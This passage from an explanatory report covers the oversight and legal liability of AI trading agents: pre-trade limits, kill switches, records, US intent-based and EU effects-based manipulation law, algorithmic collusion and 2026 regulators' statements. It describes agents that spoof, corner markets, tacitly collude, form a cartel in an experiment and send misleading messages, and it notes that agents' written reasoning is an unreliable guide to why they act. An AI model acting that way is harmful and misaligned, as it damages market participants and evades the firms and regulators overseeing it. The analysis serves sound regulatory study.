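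| An agent takes a harmful action that software can recognise | Refusing the action, which worked in the simulated town when the operator was honest | A short list of permitted trades |
| Spoofing | Better detectors, which made it less effective | Batch auctions with secret orders |
| Loss-making trades that move a benchmark | None | Checking trades together with the positions that gain from them |
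| Rivals punish undercutting | Hiding rivals' past prices; protecting sellers that undercut; mixing learning methods. All helped in part | Fines on coordinated pricing |
| Bidders signal and retaliate | Hiding bidders' names, with some supporting evidence from spectrum auctions | Rounding order sizes |
| Firms divide a market | Sanctions, which had a large effect; a written ban, which had no reliable one | Audits of groups of agents |
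| Dealers keep their quotes wide | Sending more orders to the best quotes, where good timing brought a small gain in low-risk periods | Human review of wide quotes when risk is low |
| A learning bias keeps trading low | Letting agents update estimates for orders they did not place, as Tran and Yu did | Training with more exploration |
| Many agents react alike | Mixing language models, which lowered prices in most of Lee's markets | Rewards for using different information; delayed publication of total positions |
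| Agents mislead others through messages | A model that reviews requests, which missed part of a pump-and-dump | Reviewing orders and messages together |

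## Supervising live markets and deciding who is liable

Most of the successful remedies worked in simulations, where researchers could read every order and rerun the market. In live trading, a firm sees only its own agent, an exchange sees only its own venue, and nobody can rerun the market. Supervisors have to block some orders in advance and reconstruct the rest from records. If an agent still does harm, a court or regulator has to decide which person or company is liable.

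### Limits, kill switches and records

The US Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange, including orders from customers who connect their own software. The checks must block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price or size looks like a mistake. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to run similar checks.

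Checking each order on its own will not stop an agent from cornering a market. With a limit of five units per order, an agent could still buy 80 of a market's 100 units one at a time. The software has to add each order to the agent's existing holdings and futures, and check the total, before it lets the order through.

A kill switch cancels an agent's open orders and prevents new ones. EU rules require algorithmic trading firms to have one, along with monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds of unexpected activity. Speed matters because losses can build quickly. Knight Capital's faulty program, described earlier, lost the firm almost $10 million a minute.

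But a kill switch does little against a squeeze. If a firm switches off its agent after the agent has bought 80 units and 60 futures, the futures sellers can still find only 20 units elsewhere, and the firm is no longer selling its 80 at any price. The firm therefore needs a person who can take over the position and sell or lend the units on reasonable terms.

Standard order records show what an agent did and when. To find out why, an investigator also needs the version of the agent that was running, its instructions, the data and messages it received, and its notes. A reinforcement-learning agent that keeps learning may behave differently a week later, so the firm has to save copies of it. A language-model agent may depend on a model that its developer later withdraws, and then nobody can reproduce the agent's decisions.

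### What one firm's records cannot show

In the two-agent corner described earlier, each agent owns 40 of the 100 units and holds 30 futures. The table uses the same formula as before, holdings plus futures minus total supply.

| Records examined | Calculation | Units the sellers must buy |
|---|---|---|
| First firm's | 40 + 30 − 100 = −30 | None |
| Second firm's | 40 + 30 − 100 = −30 | None |
| Both firms' | 80 + 60 − 100 = 40 | 40 |

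Two competent compliance departments could each approve their own agent's position. The futures exchange could add up both agents' futures, but it might not know who owns the underlying units.

US commodity law treats traders who act under "an expressed or implied agreement or understanding" as one person when applying position limits. Two copies of a model that reach the same position independently have no such understanding, so each keeps its own limit.

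Records also tend to leave out some of the markets where an agent can trade. The Consolidated Audit Trail, a database the SEC ordered in 2012, tracks orders for US shares and options across exchanges, but not futures. An agent that loses money on shares to move a benchmark may profit from a contract the database does not cover.

The records also may not show which agents are alike. In the EU, firms' reports to regulators identify the algorithm behind an investment decision, but each firm assigns its own codes, so two firms that use the same model will report different codes. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) treats registration and identification of autonomous agents as part of the legal infrastructure that governments need to build. If a register recorded the underlying model, an exchange could at least notice when a large part of its trading depended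 on a single model.

Even a regulator with everybody's records would face many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 pairs of agents trade in similar ways, and in 10 of those pairs the agents punish each other for competing. A screen that catches nine of the 10 but flags 5 percent of the other 990 will flag about 59 pairs, and only about 15 percent of those will be colluding. The rest may have reacted to the same news. Forcing one agent in a pair to deviate could separate the two groups, but a regulator cannot copy a live exchange to run that test.

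In October 2026 Michael Selig, who chairs the CFTC (the US futures regulator), said that the agency was building its own AI to police markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. The AI should help the agency search large records, but the agency will still lack any records that nobody collects.

### Who answers for an agent

A court cannot fine or imprison software, so liability has to fall on the people and companies around it. In the US, the easiest way to hold a firm liable is often to show that it failed in its duty to supervise. A CFTC regulation requires registered firms to supervise diligently how their staff and agents handle customers' accounts and the rest of their regulated business. "Agents" here traditionally means people and companies, but employees choose, test and switch on the software, and the CFTC can examine how the firm supervised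 those employees.

A regulator can enforce such a duty without proving that anyone wanted to manipulate a market. The SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million in 2013 under the Market Access Rule, although nobody at the firm had meant to send the bad orders. In 2024 the CFTC fined J.P. Morgan's securities business $200 million for supervision failures because its surveillance systems had missed billions of orders.

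Britain also makes individual managers accountable. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England named its regime for senior managers, together with the rules on market conduct, as an existing safeguard against trading models that collude or manipulate. It warned that such behaviour might emerge "without the human manager's intention or awareness". Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, discussed the risks of trading agents that use deep learning in his 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*. He warned that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*.

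An agent trades too fast for a manager to approve each order, but the manager can still be accountable for what it does. The manager would be responsible for the limits, the tests and the decision to keep the agent running. It is harder to say what counts as reasonable supervision when an agent does something that did not show up in testing.

These duties apply mainly to regulated firms, so a private customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account has no comparable duty. The broker must still apply its order checks, but Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for supervising outside agents. A duty to supervise is also hard to enforce when the agent's conduct is lawful. If two agents keep prices high without an agreement, a regulator would struggle to explain what their managers should have prevented.

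### Intent in American law

The main US rules against manipulation differ in how much they require an authority to prove about somebody's state of mind.

| US rule | What the authority must prove | Difficulty if the agent found the strategy itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulating commodity prices | The trader could create an artificial price, meant to and did | Perhaps nobody wanted an artificial price |
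| Bans on manipulation by fraud, in commodities and securities | Deception, either intentional or reckless | Real trades may not deceive anyone |
| Ban on spoofing in commodities | Intent to cancel an order before execution | Training produced the cancellations, and nobody planned them |
| Market Access Rule and duty to supervise | Inadequate controls or supervision | None over intent, but only certain firms are covered |

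Michael Coscia, whose program was described earlier, was the first person convicted under the spoofing ban and received a three-year prison sentence in 2016. The programmer who wrote the software testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The software cancelled the large orders if anyone began to fill them. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled about 36 percent of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08 percent of his large ones.

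If a reinforcement-learning agent had discovered the same strategy, the order statistics would look similar, but there would be no programmer to testify about a decoy. The statistics alone are weaker evidence, because honest dealers also cancel most of their orders as prices change. Proving recklessness would not be enough either, because the CFTC stated in 2013 guidance that reckless trading does not count as spoofing.

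The firm's own tests could provide the missing evidence of intent. If its staff see the agent spoof in a simulation and deploy it anyway, a prosecutor can argue that they intended the result. A firm that never tested its agent would leave no such evidence, so under a law based on intent alone, firms would be safer knowing less. The duty to supervise partly corrects this, because a regulator can treat the missing test as a failure in itself.

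Language-model agents also leave evidence in the text they write. An agent might write that it will place a large order and cancel it before anyone can trade against it. That looks like intent, but a court would still have to decide whether to attribute it to the agent's owner, who may never have read the text. The earlier experiments also showed that such text is an unreliable guide to why an agent acts.

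### Effects in European law

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, defines much manipulation by its effects. A trade, order or other behaviour counts as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It also counts if it secures, or is likely to secure, a price at an "abnormal or artificial level". The trader can avoid liability by proving that they had a legitimate reason and followed a market practice the regulator accepts, so purpose still matters.

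The regulation lists examples that fit several of the strategies described earlier. One is securing a dominant position over supply or demand in a way that is likely to fix prices or create other unfair trading conditions, such as by cornering a financial instrument. Another is placing algorithmic orders, including cancelled ones, that make it harder for others to identify genuine orders. A regulator can apply both without proving what the agent or its developer intended, but the EU directive on criminal penalties for market abuse requires intent for serious offences.

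An effects test suits software better, but the regulator still has to estimate what the normal price would have been, which is difficult for the reasons discussed earlier. The regulation is also poorly suited to agents that hold back from trading. In the simulated Kyle market, the agents kept prices inaccurate by ordering less than competing traders would have, and it would be hard to call a smaller honest order a misleading signal.

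In *AI Trading and the Limits of EU Law Enforcement in Deterring Market Manipulation* (2022), the legal scholar Alessio Azzutti concluded that this system does not credibly deter manipulation by AI. He proposed centring the definition of manipulation on harm, creating several layers of liability so that responsibility doesn't depend on finding one guilty person, and paying private "bounty hunters" to help find manipulation.

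Arithmetic partly explains his concern with deterrence. EU countries must be able to fine companies at least €15 million for manipulation. Suppose a firm gains €5 million from a scheme and would lose that gain and another €15 million if caught. The scheme is profitable on average if the chance of detection and proof is below 25 percent. Bounty hunters could raise that chance, but they would have to work mostly from public data, without the agents' instructions or the identities behind the orders. They would probably be more useful against spoofing, which leaves a pattern in the order book, than against a corner spread over several markets.

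### Collusion without an agreement

Competition law has a different gap. American law forbids agreements to restrict competition, not high prices as such. EU law also forbids "concerted practices", in which firms coordinate without a full agreement, but a concerted practice still requires some form of contact, and firms remain free to adapt intelligently to what rivals do.

The required contact can be slight. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the administrator of a Lithuanian travel booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that a court could presume that agencies that knew of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless they had, for example, publicly distanced themselves from it. Language-model agents that read messages from rivals could create a similar problem for their owners. The cartel that three agents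 formed in the vending-machine experiment would be a much clearer case, although a court would have to decide whether software can bind its owner as an employee can.

The gap remains for agents that respond only to prices. In his 2019 article, Harrington proposed closing it by prohibiting certain pricing algorithms outright. He argued that the law focuses on communication because nobody can observe a manager's plan to punish price cuts. An investigator can, however, read a pricing algorithm's code or test how it responds to a series of past prices. Under this rule, a firm could be liable for using a prohibited algorithm even if it never contacted a rival.

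To decide which algorithms to prohibit, Harrington suggested a programme of research:

1. Let agents learn in simulated markets until some groups charge competitive prices and others collude.
2. Compare the strategies they learned, and look for properties that occur in collusion but not in competition.
3. Forbid those properties and let the agents learn again, to see whether prices fall and whether the agents lose the ability to respond efficiently to changes in the market.

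This approach lets an authority test one firm's algorithm without copying the whole market. But later experiments point to several objections.

The most basic problem is that competing firms also respond to price cuts. In the earlier pricing example, a firm that cares only about its current profit matches about 43 percent of a rival's price cut. A ban on responding would therefore forbid ordinary competition. To ban only responses that are too strong, the authority would need to know how customers behave in that market.

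The ban could also miss many cases of high prices. Tran and Yu trained some agents not to undercut, and those agents kept prices far above the competitive level without punishing anyone. They would pass Harrington's test, and so would Q-learners that gave up large orders after bad luck. In financial markets, where agents usually see a noisy price instead of each other's actions, even real punishment was difficult to detect.

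Finally, an authority may not know what to test. A language-model agent's response depends on its prompt, its notes and the current version of the model, and the owner can change any of these within hours. The authority would have to test the agent as it ran on the day in question, which again requires good records. A rule against high regret, the profit a seller misses by not choosing better prices, would avoid some of these problems, but it could penalise a firm whose agent simply sets prices badly.

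### California's law on shared pricing software

No US statute has adopted Harrington's ban in general form. California came closer than most states when it amended its main competition law, the Cartwright Act, effective 1 January 2026. The core of the new section makes it illegal to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" in an agreement that unlawfully limits competition (Counsel Stack, *California § 16729*, 2025). An algorithm is common if two or more people use it and it uses competitors' data to influence prices or commercial terms (Cleary Gottlieb, *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*).

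This provision still requires an agreement. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith describe it in *AB 325 and SB 763* as "same prohibited conduct, new lower pleading standard". The provision would not cover two firms whose separately built agents learn to keep prices high. If the firms instead rent the same language model and show it rivals' prices, they might have a common pricing algorithm, but a claimant would still have to prove a conspiracy between them.

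Other parts of the amendments create liability for coercing someone to adopt prices that a common algorithm recommends, according to Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026). They also make it easier to start a lawsuit. Claimants in federal court generally have to allege facts that rule out independent action, but California no longer requires this at the start of a case. The claimant may then get access to the agents' prompts and logs, which could show whether there was an agreement. It is unclear whether federal courts will apply the easier standard to claims under California law.

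California also raised the penalties. Companies now face criminal fines of up to $6 million and new civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to Alston & Bird (2025). But legislators dropped an earlier plan to ban pricing algorithms that use competitors' non-public data. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) attributes that decision to worries about overly broad legislation. The ban would not have covered agents that rely on public prices. Some other states and cities have narrower laws, such as New York's, which concerns housing rents.

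### What regulators said in 2026

The CFTC had adopted no special rules for trading agents by early December 2026. In May, the CFTC's Selig said the agency might introduce rules on the use of AI by exchanges and other regulated bodies (Corso, 2026, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*). In September, the agency announced a public forum on AI and "agentic finance" for 28 October. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) reported before the forum that its agenda listed topics for discussion but no proposals.

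At the forum, Selig imagined a refrigerator that earns income from the cryptocurrency Ether and spends it on groceries. He asked whether its developer would have to register, who would be responsible for its actions, and how a regulator could identify the customer behind its trades. He said existing rules assume that regulators can identify each participant and its role. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) also reports that he warned that agents built on similar models might trade alike. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that he promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views.

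The Bank of England moved further towards new rules, though it has not proposed any specific ones for trading agents. In April it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, saying it was already running simulations, including work on agents that sell together in a crisis (Insurance Journal, 2026). In June, Breeden (2026), its deputy governor for financial stability, told a European Central Bank forum that the next technology surprise must not become a test of financial stability.

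*Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem) quotes the same speech at length. In it, Breeden said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She thought it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for every action. The Bank was studying whether agents' goals could include public policy aims, and whether markets need kill switches that could stop trading everywhere if faulty models caused a collapse. Reuters called the speech a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough (Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*).

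No single firm could stop a crash driven by many similar agents, but a market-wide switch would. It would also stop honest traders from buying at low prices or reducing their risks, so deciding whether to use it would be hard.

Breeden's speech was mainly about stability. In November, Hall returned to collusion, warning that autonomous trading agents could behave collusively, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Thirteen months earlier, he had told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

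The Bank is also working with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and Germany's Bundesbank on a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes the aim as observing and analysing how such agents behave. Regulators could then have their own results on groups of agents, instead of depending on academic experiments and what firms choose to report.

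### Relying on existing law or changing it

Supporters of existing law can point out that it already covers more than the debate about intent suggests. Supervision duties apply whether a person or a machine devised a strategy, and the EU can act on a strategy's effects. Few financial firms yet give agents much freedom. In a survey published in October 2026 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK markets regulator, 46 percent of respondents had agents that could act within defined restrictions. Another 22 percent reported agents with conditional autonomy and only 2 percent reported broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

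Detailed rules can also fail. In 2015 the CFTC proposed to register certain algorithmic traders and get access to their source code. Firms objected strongly, partly because the code is their most valuable secret. In 2020 the agency abandoned the plan and adopted broad principles that put the main duty on exchanges. The proposal would have suited today's agents poorly anyway, because the source code of a program that calls a language model reveals little about how the agent will trade.

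The case for change is strongest for tacit collusion, which supervision and enforcement cannot stop because it is legal however much customers overpay. Identity is another weak point. Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee found questions of accountability, liability and compensation unresolved, and that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, for whom and with what authority. The head of the Financial Conduct Authority said in June that "legislation will never keep up", though he was arguing for closer cooperation with firms rather than a new statute.

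Existing law can cover much of the manipulation by single agents, provided that regulators treat deploying an untested agent as a failure of supervision. A ban on colluding algorithms would fill a real gap in the law, but no test yet reliably distinguishes them from competing algorithms in a noisy financial market. Better records and a way to identify agents across firms would help regulators enforce existing law, and a future ban would be unworkable without them.
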